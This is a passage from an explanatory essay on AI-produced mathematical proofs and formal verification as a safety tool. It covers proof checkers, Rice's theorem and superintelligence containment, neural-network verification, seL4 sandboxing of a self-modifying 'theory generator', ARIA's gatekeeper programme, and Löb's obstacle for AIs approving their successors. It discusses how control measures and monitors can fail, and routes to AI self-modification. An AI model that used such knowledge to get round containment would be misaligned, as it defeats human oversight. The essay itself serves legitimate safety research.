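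The proof was kept, but nobody could read it. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. At first, mathematicians therefore learned little more than they would have from the one-bit machine. Most had long believed the hypothesis, as Williams (2026) notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The single bit confirmed many results that had assumed the hypothesis, but mathematicians had hoped for new ideas. This supports Bob's view that the answer alone would not change very much.

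Alpöge also steered the search instead of handing a theorem to a sealed box. He moved it from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), and he credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

The proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture came closer to the sealed box. The conjecture concerns polynomials of degree d whose inputs are bits and whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. If the output varies enough, some input must have an influence of at least 1/poly(d), meaning one over a polynomial in d. It follows that on yes-or-no questions, a classical computer can match a quantum computer on most inputs while reading at most polynomially more of the input. Physical Superintelligence's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) describes a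 research system that ran copies of a non-public Anthropic model. Clark recounts in *Import AI 480* that the system had a complete proof on the third day and that Lean accepted it.

A proof checker can verify an attack as readily as a defence. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a kind of encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. An internal Claude model had found the results, and Lean had checked the proofs. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (The Record, 2026) reported that three of the papers support the security of some lattice systems and one describes a new attack. The one-bit design would have revealed that the attack existed without revealing how to carry it out.

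Some of the year's results were refutations, which required new constructions. In May an OpenAI language model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In July a counterexample that people found with Anthropic's model Fable refuted the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture says that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse whenever a certain determinant is a nonzero constant. One can check a counterexample by calculating the determinant and showing that the map sends two different points to the same place. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that this one was extremely quick to verify but would have been very hard to find by brute force. Mathematicians would have learned much less from a bare "yes, a counterexample exists"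 than from the formula.

Claude, Fable and the OpenAI model behind the unit distance result are general language models, not programs that know only mathematics. Physical Superintelligence added a specialised research system, but the model inside it was Anthropic's. The success of these models is evidence that a general model can do what people wanted from a theory generator. As with the Darwin Gödel Machine, we still don't know whether a model with narrower knowledge could do the same.

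Formal proofs have also become much easier to produce. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and runs to about 500,000 lines. In 2026 Anthropic's AI translated a known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, Hales reports. Not every AI result comes with a formal proof. In October OpenAI released 722 papers, fewer than half of them with any Lean code. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, Xena's author found that the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

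### When proving requires inventing

Bob's dilemma and the reply to the original forum comment both assume that an AI can prove theorems without also thinking them up. But long proofs usually need intermediate results, and often new definitions, that don't appear in the theorem's statement. A strong prover has to think these up, even if it never shows them to anyone.

OpenAI's AI, for example, invented a new mathematical object to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, a question that a person had chosen. Subhash Khot had stated the conjecture years earlier. It implies that for many optimisation problems even a slightly better approximate answer is very hard to compute. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for most of her career, told her husband that the AI's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". She also found the paper so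 badly written that she needed AI to read it.

Sometimes the AI supplied part of the theorem as well. In November Anthropic and OpenAI separately proved Leslie Valiant's conjecture that VP ≠ VNP, long treated as a warm-up for P ≠ NP. It says that no reasonably small circuit of additions and multiplications can calculate the permanent, a number that depends on the entries of an n×n grid. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic proved the circuit needs a size of at least exp(c·(log n)^(4/3)) for some constant c, while OpenAI's exponent was 5/4. Either bound settles the conjecture, but nobody had asked for those particular exponents.

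OpenAI's result on matrix multiplication is even more striking. Multiplying two n×n matrices takes roughly n^ω steps for large n, and researchers have tried since the 1960s to find the smallest possible ω. Many of Aaronson's colleagues were extremely confident that it was 2. OpenAI proved that it is exactly 9/4, as Aaronson (2026) recounts in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*. Few mathematicians would have thought to give a one-bit prover the theorem "ω = 9/4".

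They could still have found the answer one bit at a time, by asking for proofs that ω is above 2 and below 2.5, then narrowing the range until somebody guessed 9/4. The strict machine can therefore help people find a theorem if they know what kind of answer they want. This weakens Bob's claim that the machine would be useless, at least for questions about numbers. The machine wouldn't help much with a tiling agent, because researchers don't yet know what form the answer should take.

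| Result | Who or what found it | Where the statement came from |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture is false | An OpenAI language model | Erdős's conjecture; the model supplied the construction |
| Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions | People using Fable | A long-standing conjecture; the counterexample was new |
| Unique Games Conjecture | OpenAI's AI | Khot |
| Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture | A research system running an Anthropic model | Aaronson and Ambainis; the system later improved the result twice |
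| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge with Claude | Riemann; people wrote the formal version |
| VP ≠ VNP | Anthropic's and OpenAI's AI | Valiant; the exact bounds were new |
| ω = 9/4 | OpenAI's AI | People asked for the number; the AI supplied it |

People had posed the underlying question in all these cases. Inventing an object for one proof is also easier than proposing a concept that mathematicians go on to use for its own sake. So few people understand the proofs that it is too early to say how many such concepts they contain. But a rule that an AI may only prove and never invent would have prohibited much of what made these systems successful. The strict design limits the AI's affordances by restricting what people see of its inventions, but it doesn't make the AI less inventive.

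The LessWrong post *Is progress in ML-assisted theorem-proving beneficial?* raises the related worry that nobody knows how to bound the problems that superhuman mathematical reasoning could solve, which might include real-world planning. Yudkowsky reacted similarly to the Riemann proof, according to Williams, calling the hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Williams thinks Yudkowsky may be right, but also that this kind of intelligence might not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't establish which view is correct, because the model that found it already had general training.

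### A theorem about a proof checker

AI has also proved a theorem that matters directly for the safety of the one-bit design. After the bugs of summer 2026, Breitner wanted a proof checker that could never accept a false proof. At the end of July he asked Claude to build one that would justify each step in set theory as it went. After a few weeks the checker could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the approach was too slow for practical use.

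His next checker, con-leche, has a single proof that covers the whole program, so it doesn't have to justify every step afresh. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision, according to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026). The proof shows that anything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning that one can read its statements as truths about sets. A contradiction can't be true of anything, so con-leche can't accept a proof of one. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, and it was the checker that checked the Riemann proof in just over three minutes.

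The guarantee assumes that set theory is consistent, and it relies on Lean's official kernel, which checked the proof about con-leche. A bug in the compiler that turns con-leche into a working program could still cause errors. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust and to prove that the translation follows the same algorithm. The two versions depend on different compilers, which are unlikely to share a bug.

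Claude wrote the checker that will judge an untrusted AI's proofs, but people can rely on it without trusting Claude if they read the statement of the theorem and confirm its proof with a checker that Claude didn't write. Breitner decided what the theorem should establish, and he could build on a model of Lean's logic that Mario Carneiro had already developed.

This is the kind of help the forum commenter hoped for, but on a much easier subject. Logicians have long known precisely what it means for a checker never to accept a false proof, but no one has yet defined Friendliness as precisely.

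## What can be proved about a bounded program

Breitner's theorem covers everything that a single program, con-leche, could ever accept. The owners of a theory generator might want a similar theorem about their machine, for example that it never writes to its own code. People sometimes say that computer science forbids such theorems about AI, usually with Rice's theorem in mind.

### Rice's theorem

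A computer can easily count the lines in a program, but it is much harder to tell whether the program will ever print the letter X or take an action outside a permitted set. The last two properties are semantic, meaning that they depend on the program's behaviour and not on how someone wrote it. A semantic property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Rice's theorem shows that, for any non-trivial semantic property, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether the program has it.

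The theorem follows from the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops on a given input. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) compares a supposed solution with a library catalogue that states whether each book will have a sequel. One author looks up his own book and does the opposite of what the catalogue says. A program can do the same with a halting tester by running the tester on itself, then looping forever if the answer is "halts" and stopping if the answer is "runs forever".

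Now suppose somebody had a tester for a semantic property P. Assume that a program that runs forever and outputs nothing lacks P. (If it has P, the same argument works for the opposite property.) Some program Q has P, because P is non-trivial. To find out whether a program T halts on an input i, one could do the following:

1. Write a new program R. Whatever input x it receives, R first runs T on i and ignores the result. It then runs Q on x.
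2. Ask the tester whether R has P.
3. If the answer is yes, T halts on i, because R must have got past T and gone on to behave exactly like Q. If the answer is no, T runs forever, because R never reached Q.

A tester for P could be used to solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so the tester can't exist. The argument works for any P, including "never gives a harmful answer", if someone could define that, so no algorithm can sort all possible AI systems into safe and unsafe ones.

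### Programs designed for a proof

The theorem is about a tester that has to be right about every program. It doesn't apply to a verifier that sometimes answers "don't know", which can still prove a great deal. It also doesn't rule out writing a particular program together with a proof about it, as Breitner and Claude did.

Suppose a variable starts at 0, and each pass of a loop adds 1 to it if it is below 10 and otherwise resets it to 0. If the variable takes up 64 bits of memory, it could hold any of 2⁶⁴ values, but nobody has to check them all to prove that it never exceeds 10. It starts below 10, and neither step can raise it above 10. A statement like this, which is true at the start and stays true after every step, is called an invariant. Much of the work of verifying software consists of finding invariants.

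Melo and colleagues generalise the idea. If engineers start with components that provably have some property, and combine them only in ways that provably preserve it, everything they build will have that property. They can build infinitely many programs this way, though the method excludes many other safe programs. It is hard to apply to AI because training produces a neural network's weights, and nobody designs them around such a property.

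### Whether the theorem forbids containment

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) applies the halting problem to an AI far more intelligent than any person. The paper defines such an AI as containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm people, and otherwise lets it act. The strategy needs a function Harm(R, D), which decides whether a program R would harm people when its input is D, the state of the world.

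To show that nobody can write this function, they describe a program called HaltHarm, which runs a program T on an input I and then runs HarmHumans, which harms people. HaltHarm does harm only if T halts, so anyone who could compute Harm for every program could solve the halting problem, which is known to be unsolvable.

The proof is sound, but its definition of containment is very demanding, because the control strategy has to let every harmless program through. The theorem doesn't rule out a guard that blocks whatever it can't prove harmless, and such a guard would keep people safe. It would reject HaltHarm on finding HarmHumans in the code. It would also reject many harmless programs, perhaps so many that the AI would be useless, but computability theory doesn't determine how many.

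Alfonseca and colleagues considered restricting the programs, and they note that formal verification works for narrow classes of software, such as train scheduling. They argue that it can't help with a superintelligence, which would have powerful sensors, take the state of the world as its input and run programs in a general-purpose language. In their view, people would want its help with epidemics and climate change, and a restricted program couldn't provide it. This argument depends on what people want the AI to do, so it is weaker against a theory generator for mathematics, whose input is a conjecture. The programming language also matters less than they suggest, since Rust is a general-purpose language and Breitner has a proof about the Rust version of con-leche.

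### AI that always halts

Melo and colleagues respond to the same theorem by proposing that AI systems should always stop after a finite number of steps. An ordinary neural network already does this, because it computes each output with a fixed number of operations. If its input has L bits, there are 2ᴸ possible inputs. Given a judge function J(i, o) that determines whether output o is acceptable for input i, a computer could in principle run the network on every input and judge every result. Whether the network always behaves acceptably is therefore decidable, meaning that an algorithm can settle it.

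A program that always halts can still have undecidable behaviour. Consider a program that takes any whole number n, runs program T on input i for n steps, and prints 1 if T has stopped by then and 0 if it hasn't. This program always halts, but asking whether it ever prints 1 is the same as asking whether T halts on i, which is the halting problem. The network's behaviour is decidable because its inputs are also limited in size.

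A limit on memory can make a program's behavior provable even if the program never halts. A machine with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ possible states. If it receives no input and follows fixed rules, it must repeat a state within 2ⁿ steps and then cycle forever. Observing it for that long would therefore show everything it will ever do. Every real computer has finite memory, so the obstacle in practice is the number of steps this can take.

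The computation needed grows extremely quickly with memory. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) contrast 2⁸⁰ steps, which they consider tractable, with 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, the number of states of a machine with a million bits of memory (only 125 kilobytes), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, an earlier version of the same paper. At a billion states a second, one computer would need about 38 million years to go through 2⁸⁰ states, and a million computers would need about 38 years. The larger number has more than 300,000 digits, so no amount of hardware would help.

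More practically, halting lets a judge check the output before anyone uses it. Melo and colleagues suggest a filter that runs the judge on each output and replaces rejected outputs with a fallback that the judge accepts. The whole system then satisfies the judge by construction, even if nobody understands the network inside.

A filter like this suits a machine that answers questions, because "no answer" is nearly always an acceptable fallback, but a car at high speed may have no such option. The filter also leaves all the difficulty to whoever writes the judge, as Melo and colleagues acknowledge. And a judge that looks at one output at a time can miss harm that builds up over several. According to the 2024 version, the guarantee breaks down when a program runs a language model in a loop as an agent, since the loop may never end and the judge has assessed only single outputs. The paper proposes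 a counter that forces the whole agent into a final state after a fixed number of steps, with few enough final states, perhaps 32, for specialists to examine each one.

None of this prevents harm before the program stops. A system could print a dangerous design in its first second and then halt, and Melo and colleagues accept that halting doesn't guarantee alignment. A time limit is still a useful precaution for a theory generator, because it stops any simulated successor along with the rest of the program and sacrifices only the proofs that would have taken longer.

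### Proving a bound without trying every input

Engineers avoid going through 2ᴸ inputs by reasoning about whole ranges of them at once. A very small neural network is enough to show the method. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and its output is

y = max(0, x₁ − x₂) + 2·max(0, x₂ − 0.5)

Each "max" is a ReLU, a very common type of neuron that passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. The specification sets an upper limit on y.

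The simplest approach, interval arithmetic, tracks the lowest and highest value that each part of the network could have. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the first neuron gives at most 1. The second gives at most 0.5, which the network doubles to 1. Adding these two bounds proves that y ≤ 2.

This bound is correct but too high, because the two parts can't reach their maximums together. The first reaches its maximum only when x₂ is 0, and the second only when x₂ is 1. Interval arithmetic doesn't account for the fact that both neurons use the same x₂.

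Splitting the problem recovers some of that information. If x₂ is at most 0.5, the second neuron gives 0 and the first gives at most 1, so y ≤ 1. If x₂ is at least 0.5, the first neuron gives at most 0.5 and the second part at most 1, so y ≤ 1.5. Together, the two cases prove y ≤ 1.5 everywhere. Splitting the upper half at 0.75 lowers the bound to 1.25, and splitting again at 0.875 lowers it to 1.125.

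The true maximum is 1, and splits like these approach it but never reach it. To reach it, a verifier has to keep the formulas, not just the ranges. When both neurons are active, the network's output is x₁ + x₂ − 1, and when only the second is active, it is 2x₂ − 1. Both are at most 1. When only the first is active, the output is x₁ − x₂, and when neither is, it is 0.

Modern verifiers combine these ideas in a strategy called branch and bound. They carry simple formulas through the network as upper and lower bounds, and split the problem wherever the bounds are too loose. One split is enough to prove that y never exceeds 1.6. The tighter limit of 1.01 also holds, but proving it by splitting the range of x₂ takes much longer. In the worst case, a verifier has to consider every combination of active and inactive neurons, up to 2ᵏ combinations for a network with k neurons.

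### Aircraft, image classifiers and an operating system

In 2017 researchers at Stanford used a method of this kind on ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to steer to avoid collisions. The system used 45 neural networks with 300 ReLU neurons each. Each network has up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) combinations of active and inactive neurons, but the researchers could rule out most of them without checking each one. One specification required that the network not advise that there is no conflict when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The proof covers every position and speed in the specified range, which test flights could not do.

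Verifying these networks was then a research result, but MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* now takes engineers through it as the sixth step of a tutorial.

The same networks were still among the benchmarks at the 2025 round of the field's annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes 25 sets of problems and eight teams, one of which withdrew. A tool earned 10 points for proving a property or finding a counterexample, lost 150 for a wrong answer, and got nothing if it ran out of time. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bounds with splitting in the way described above. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest round, held in Lisbon, which again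 compared the tools' speed and the size of the problems they can handle.

The benchmarks included networks much larger than the aircraft ones, such as VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. But the specifications for image classifiers usually require only that small changes to the pixels of one picture not change its label. One of the competing tools could handle larger networks with a statistical method, but its results were probabilistic rather than certain. Kaulen and colleagues still call the verification of neural networks an open problem.

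The competition's results are also less certain than a proof in Lean. A tool that reports that a property fails must produce a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network. The rules require no comparable evidence when a tool reports that a property holds, so a mistake can go unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample.

A language model that could form theories would be far larger than VGG-16, but the bigger problem is specifying what to prove about it. Nobody can yet express "never tries to deceive" as a range of permitted outputs.

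Ordinary software is easier to verify, because people write it in parts with definite purposes. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, the innermost part of an operating system, which controls which programs can use which parts of memory. In 2009 its developers completed a proof that the kernel's roughly 8,700 lines of C do exactly what its specification says. The proof took about 200,000 lines, more than twenty for each line of C. Nora Ammann, who directs a British research programme on verified AI, recalls that seL4 and other verified components withstood sustained attacks by friendly hackers on real systems, including a manned helicopter (*Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis, May 2026).

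The owners of a theory generator could run it as one program among others on a kernel like seL4 and give it no permission to write to the memory that holds its code and weights. A proof about the kernel would then show that the generator can't edit itself, however clever it is, without anyone having to prove anything about the neural network. The proof would assume that the processor works as designed and that the owners set the permissions correctly. It would rule out only the first route to self-modification, since the generator could still store useful strategies or give people a better design.

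### Software that AI writes and proves

Writing twenty lines of proof for each line of code is too much work for most software, but AI is making such proofs much easier to produce. In a talk in November 2025, the physicist Max Tegmark reported that AI systems could prove existing code correct in 96% of cases, up from 68% a year earlier (Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*). He also described a harder task that he calls vericoding, in which a person writes only the specification and the AI writes the program and the proof. The success rate was 82% in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. The rate is probably higher in Dafny partly because Dafny finds many steps of a proof automatically.

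These figures are a year old and predate the AI mathematics of 2026, so today's rates are probably much higher. They also don't measure whether people wrote the right specifications.

Tegmark proposes using powerful neural networks to discover algorithms, having the networks rewrite what they have learned as verified programs, and deploying only the programs. He compares this to asking a brilliant researcher who has found a new way to fly a rocket to write it down as code, instead of putting the researcher at the controls. He conjectures that more intelligent networks will be able to express a larger fraction of what they have learned in this form. That may be true of algorithms for flying rockets, but people recognise faces easily and have never managed to write down how, and greater intelligence might not have helped them.

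### From programs to the world

To show that people are safe, a proof about any program needs a world model, as the proof about the lift's software does. Dalrymple (2023) proposed combining mathematical proofs with scientific models of the world, an approach that he and others later called guaranteed safe AI. It uses a world model, a specification and a verifier, which checks a proof that the system meets the specification if the world behaves like the model. ARIA's *Funded projects*, which lists work of this kind in Britain, calls such a proof a certificate.

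For example, take a car that is driving towards a wall. In the world model, the distance d to the wall shrinks at the car's speed v, and full braking reduces v at a constant rate a. The specification says that d must never fall below 0. The certificate is the quantity

B = d − v²/(2a)

which is the distance that would be left over if the car braked fully from now on. During full braking, d shrinks at the rate v and the stopping distance v²/(2a) shrinks at the same rate, so B stays constant. If an automatic brake takes over before B falls below 0, the car therefore stops in time.

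The proof doesn't depend on who or what is driving before the brake takes over, so the driver could be a neural network that nobody understands. Ammann describes systems with the same structure, in which a main controller runs the system, a monitor watches it and a simpler backup takes over when necessary. Engineers certify the combination. Nobody could find the equivalent of B for a power grid by hand, but an AI might.

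The proof depends on a, the car's deceleration. At 20 metres per second, a car that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. On ice it might manage only 2 metres per second squared and need 100 metres, so a brake set for a dry road would act too late.

### The case for requiring proofs

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that proving safety is the only way to guarantee control of AGI. No system, however intelligent, can prove a false statement or do something provably impossible. If no proof of safety exists, Tegmark and Omohundro expect a hostile AGI will probably find the weakness.

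They propose that AI should write its discoveries as programs that come with their own proofs, and that computers should run nothing else. They don't expect these programs to be neural networks, whose inner workings they consider too messy to verify. Other machines would require proofs too. A group that wanted to release an engineered virus would need an AI to design it, a laboratory machine to make the DNA and drones to spread it, and none of these would operate without a proof of safety.

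Their argument is most convincing for computer security, where specifications can be short. "Nobody gets access without valid credentials" is fairly easy to state formally, and a proof of it would be valuable whatever happens with AGI. The virus example is much harder, because proving that a stretch of DNA is safe for people would require a world model that includes human biology, and nobody has a model that good. A laboratory machine that required such proofs might have to reject nearly every order.

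Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, adds that AI often does harm through people. A world model meant to catch such harm has to cover the social world as well as the physical one. Theories in physics usually make precise predictions, and scientists know where they apply. Theories of history, psychology and economics seldom make precise predictions, and scientists seldom know where they apply. Worden suggests using probabilities to express this uncertainty, which would make the system more cautious. However, a more uncertain model will also block more actions that are harmless.

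A correct guarantee can also fail to prevent a catastrophe. Dung and Mai (2025) argue in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that the formal definition of safety may be too narrow, or that the provably safe system may perform so much worse than its competitors that nobody uses it. They favour several layers of protection. If ten independent layers each fail one time in ten, all ten fail together only once in ten billion times, but if they always fail in the same circumstances, ten layers are no better than one. On this view, a proof is worth having even if there are other ways to achieve safety, particularly if it fails in different circumstances from the other layers.

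Ammann accepts that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions. Her programme aims to develop tools that help people examine these, for instance by searching for unusual cases, and monitors that check whether the world still matches the model. In the car example, a monitor could detect during gentle braking that the road is slippery and lower its value for a. This would not help if the car first braked in the emergency.

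### Engineer AI

Worden also proposes Engineer AI, a system that would only design things. It would produce devices, such as computer programs, each with a theory of how the device works that is simple enough for proofs. Ordinary software would check the proofs before anyone used the device. Engineer AI would settle a device's safety once, when building it, whereas a guardrail around a neural network has to check every action as it happens.

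He illustrates the idea with a circle that crosses the x-axis at a and b, and the y-axis at c. He asked several AI services to write a program that computes its area and to explain why the program is right. The centre is at X = (a + b)/2 and Y = (c² + ab)/(2c), and the area is π(Y² + (a − b)²/4). Most of the services got this right, but some programs were wrong, and some explanations didn't match the program. A proof checker would catch both kinds of mistake. It would also require someone to state that c is not 0, because the formula divides by c, and people easily overlook conditions like that.

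Worden bases his proposal on the claim that nobody can prove any general property of a large neural network, because the only theory of the network is a list of its billions of weights. This is too strong as a claim about what is possible in principle, since the ACAS Xu proofs cover infinitely many inputs and the verifiers worked directly from the weights. It is much closer to the truth as a description of what engineers can currently do with large language models.

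Engineer AI resembles a theory generator in that it only produces designs and proofs, but its subject is engineering, which includes software, so it could help people build better AI by the same route as AlphaEvolve. Worden's requirement for a simple theory offers some protection, because a new neural network wouldn't meet it. The owners could remove that protection by relaxing the requirement, and they might want to, since neural networks make current AI so capable.

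### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, the programme that Dalrymple launched and Ammann now directs. Under its original thesis, from early 2024, the programme aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be used only through a gatekeeper, a system that verifies what the AI proposes.

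In November 2025 the programme cancelled an £18 million plan to develop specialised AI for the gatekeeper approach. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every new general model had exceeded his expectations, so he now expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive without ARIA's help. This is some evidence about the original forum proposal, because a funder that wanted AI to produce safety proofs decided that building a specialised system was no longer worth the money.

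ARIA then dropped the planned second phase of its work on physical systems such as energy networks. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page says progress had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous dual-use AI might not become openly available. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. Proving that a gatekeeper works protects fewer people if others can use powerful AI without one. The programme therefore turned to strengthening what such AI might attack, beginning with software.

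ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme is due to finish at the end of 2027. Several of its theoretical projects have closed, while others continue, including one at Oxford on certifying AI agents. According to its web page as of early December 2026, the programme now invites teams to build critical software whose main security properties have machine-checked proofs, with AI doing much of the work. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. The teams work in eight-week cycles and have to state their assumptions about possible attackers. A separate group then attacks each finished system and may well find a way in that those assumptions didn't cover.

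## Why a reasoner has trouble proving its successor safe

A safety proof for an AI that rewrites itself has to cover all its later versions, whereas a firewall stays the same after somebody proves a theorem about it. People could not keep up with an AI that changed itself thousands of times, but perhaps the AI could prove each change safe before making it. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 makes this surprisingly hard.

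### The Gödel machine

The best-known design for an AI that works this way is the Gödel machine. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a machine that starts with two programs, one that acts in the world and one that searches for proofs. The search starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, what people know about the environment, and a utility function, which is a numerical measure of success. The utility is typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life.

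The searcher looks for a new program together with a proof that

u(switch to the new program now) > u(keep running the current program)

where u is the utility. When it finds such a pair, the machine runs the new program, which may replace any of the old software, including the proof searcher.

The right-hand side includes every better program that the current one might find later. Switching to a program that passes the test is therefore better than waiting for an alternative, and Schmidhuber calls such a switch globally optimal. For example, suppose the machine starts with a very general method that takes a long time to set up, in an environment where pressing a lever always earns a reward. A short proof could show that it is better to abandon the set-up and press the lever.

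A Gödel machine has to ignore any improvement it can't prove, whether because its axioms are too weak or because it runs out of time. Schmidhuber thinks this should not worry us, since humans can't do much either if no proof exists. But humans routinely adopt improvements they have tried out but not proven.

His optimality theorem also assumes that the axioms are consistent, meaning they never lead to a contradiction. Inconsistent axioms prove every statement, so they would "prove" that the machine should switch to a program that wipes its memory. Schmidhuber can assume consistency because he is reasoning about the machine from outside. But suppose the machine is considering a new program with a faster proof searcher that uses the same axioms. Finding proofs faster is useful only if the changes they justify are good, so to approve the new program the machine would apparently have to prove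 that its own proofs are reliable.

### Löb's theorem

Let T be a formal theory such as Peano arithmetic, and let □p mean "T has a proof of p". T can express □p even if its statements are only about whole numbers, because one can encode each proof as a number.

Anyone who relies on T presumably believes that □p → p, or in words, that if T proves p, then p is true. Logicians call this property soundness. Löb showed that T can prove it for a particular statement p only if T can prove p itself:

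if T proves □p → p, then T proves p.

Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, illustrates this with the Riemann hypothesis, which was still open at the time. If T could prove the seemingly harmless statement "if T proves the Riemann hypothesis, then the hypothesis is true", then by Löb's theorem it could prove the hypothesis itself. If T could prove its own soundness for every statement, it could prove both the hypothesis and its negation in the same way, so it would be inconsistent.

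The proof of Löb's theorem uses three facts about □:

- **A.** If T proves p, then T also proves □p, because T can follow the steps of a proof checker.
- **B.** T proves that □(p → q) and □p together imply □q, because one can join the two proofs.
- **C.** T proves that □p implies □□p. This is fact A again, with T itself doing the reasoning.

It also needs a sentence that refers to itself. One can use a technique of Gödel's to write a sentence ψ that amounts to "if T proves this sentence, then p". T proves that ψ is equivalent to (□ψ → p).

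Now assume that T proves □p → p. T can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose that □ψ holds, so that there is a proof of ψ.
2. Since ψ is equivalent to □ψ → p, there is also a proof of □ψ → p (by B).
3. There is a proof of □ψ as well (by C).
4. Joining these two proofs gives a proof of p (by B), so □p holds.
5. By the assumption, p is true.

T has proved that □ψ implies p, which is what ψ states, so T has proved ψ. By fact A, it also proves □ψ, and because □ψ implies p, it proves p.

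If p is the false statement 0 = 1, then □p → p is equivalent to the claim that T never proves 0 = 1, which means that T is consistent. Löb's theorem therefore implies Gödel's result that a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency. This is no reason to doubt Peano arithmetic. Mathematicians have good reasons to think it is sound, but they can't derive all of those reasons within it.

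### Tiling agents

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to AI systems that approve their own successors. They called the systems they were looking for tiling agents, because the same design would repeat from one generation to the next like tiles on a floor. *Seeking Collaborators*, a more recent description of the problem, defines a set of properties as tiling if, when both an agent and its successor have them, no self-modification will change them.

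Suppose an AI controls the gates of a reservoir, and G is the statement that water never flows over the dam. The AI takes an action b only if it can prove in T that b leads to G. It is considering handing control to a successor that plans faster but follows the same rule, with the same theory T.

The AI can't work out in advance everything that the successor will do. If it could, it would hardly need the successor. It therefore has to argue in general terms:

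1. The successor will take an action b only if T proves b → G.
2. If T proves b → G, then b really does lead to G.
3. Therefore, whatever the successor does will lead to G.

The second step is that T is sound about statements of the form b → G. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this soundness for a given action only if it can prove that the action leads to G. If the action would flood the valley, a sound theory can't prove that. The AI therefore can't establish the second step for all actions, and the argument fails.

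This can happen even if the successor is no cleverer than the AI. An exact copy would use the same theory, so the AI couldn't approve it by this argument either.

### How trust runs out

The AI can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic, and let T₁ be T₀ plus, for each statement p, the axiom that if T₀ proves p, then p is true. T₂ adds the same axioms about T₁, and T₃ adds them about T₂. An AI that uses T₃ can complete the argument about a successor that uses T₂, because the second step is now one of its axioms.

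| Generation | Theory it uses | Successor it can approve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T₃ | One that uses T₂ |
| 2 | T₂ | One that uses T₁ |
| 3 | T₁ | One that uses T₀ |
| 4 | T₀ | None |

The fourth reservoir controller can never approve a replacement, however good. Starting with a higher-numbered theory only delays this. An AI that began with T₁₀₀₀ and changed itself once a minute would reach T₀ in less than 17 hours. Combining T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on into one infinite theory doesn't help, because the AI would still have to pick a particular Tₙ for its successor, and the countdown would start from n.

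Each generation can also prove less than the one before. For example, T₁ can prove that T₀ is consistent, but T₀ can't. A self-improving AI ought to gain knowledge over time, but this one would rely on weaker mathematics as it got faster.

*Escaping the Loebian Obstacle* argues that every agent must already believe, outside its formal logic, that its reasoning is sound, or it could not confidently use that reasoning. This seems right, and it suggests that an agent doesn't need to prove its own soundness. But to use the belief in a proof about its successor, the agent has to add it to its axioms. Adding "T₀ is sound" gives it T₁, and it needs a further belief to trust T₁.

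### Parametric polymorphism

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discuss a method called parametric polymorphism, which lets every generation use the same theory. The idea is to require safety for κ more steps, where κ is a whole number that the axioms never specify. The theory, which I'll call T(κ), consists of Peano arithmetic and an extra axiom for each statement φ:

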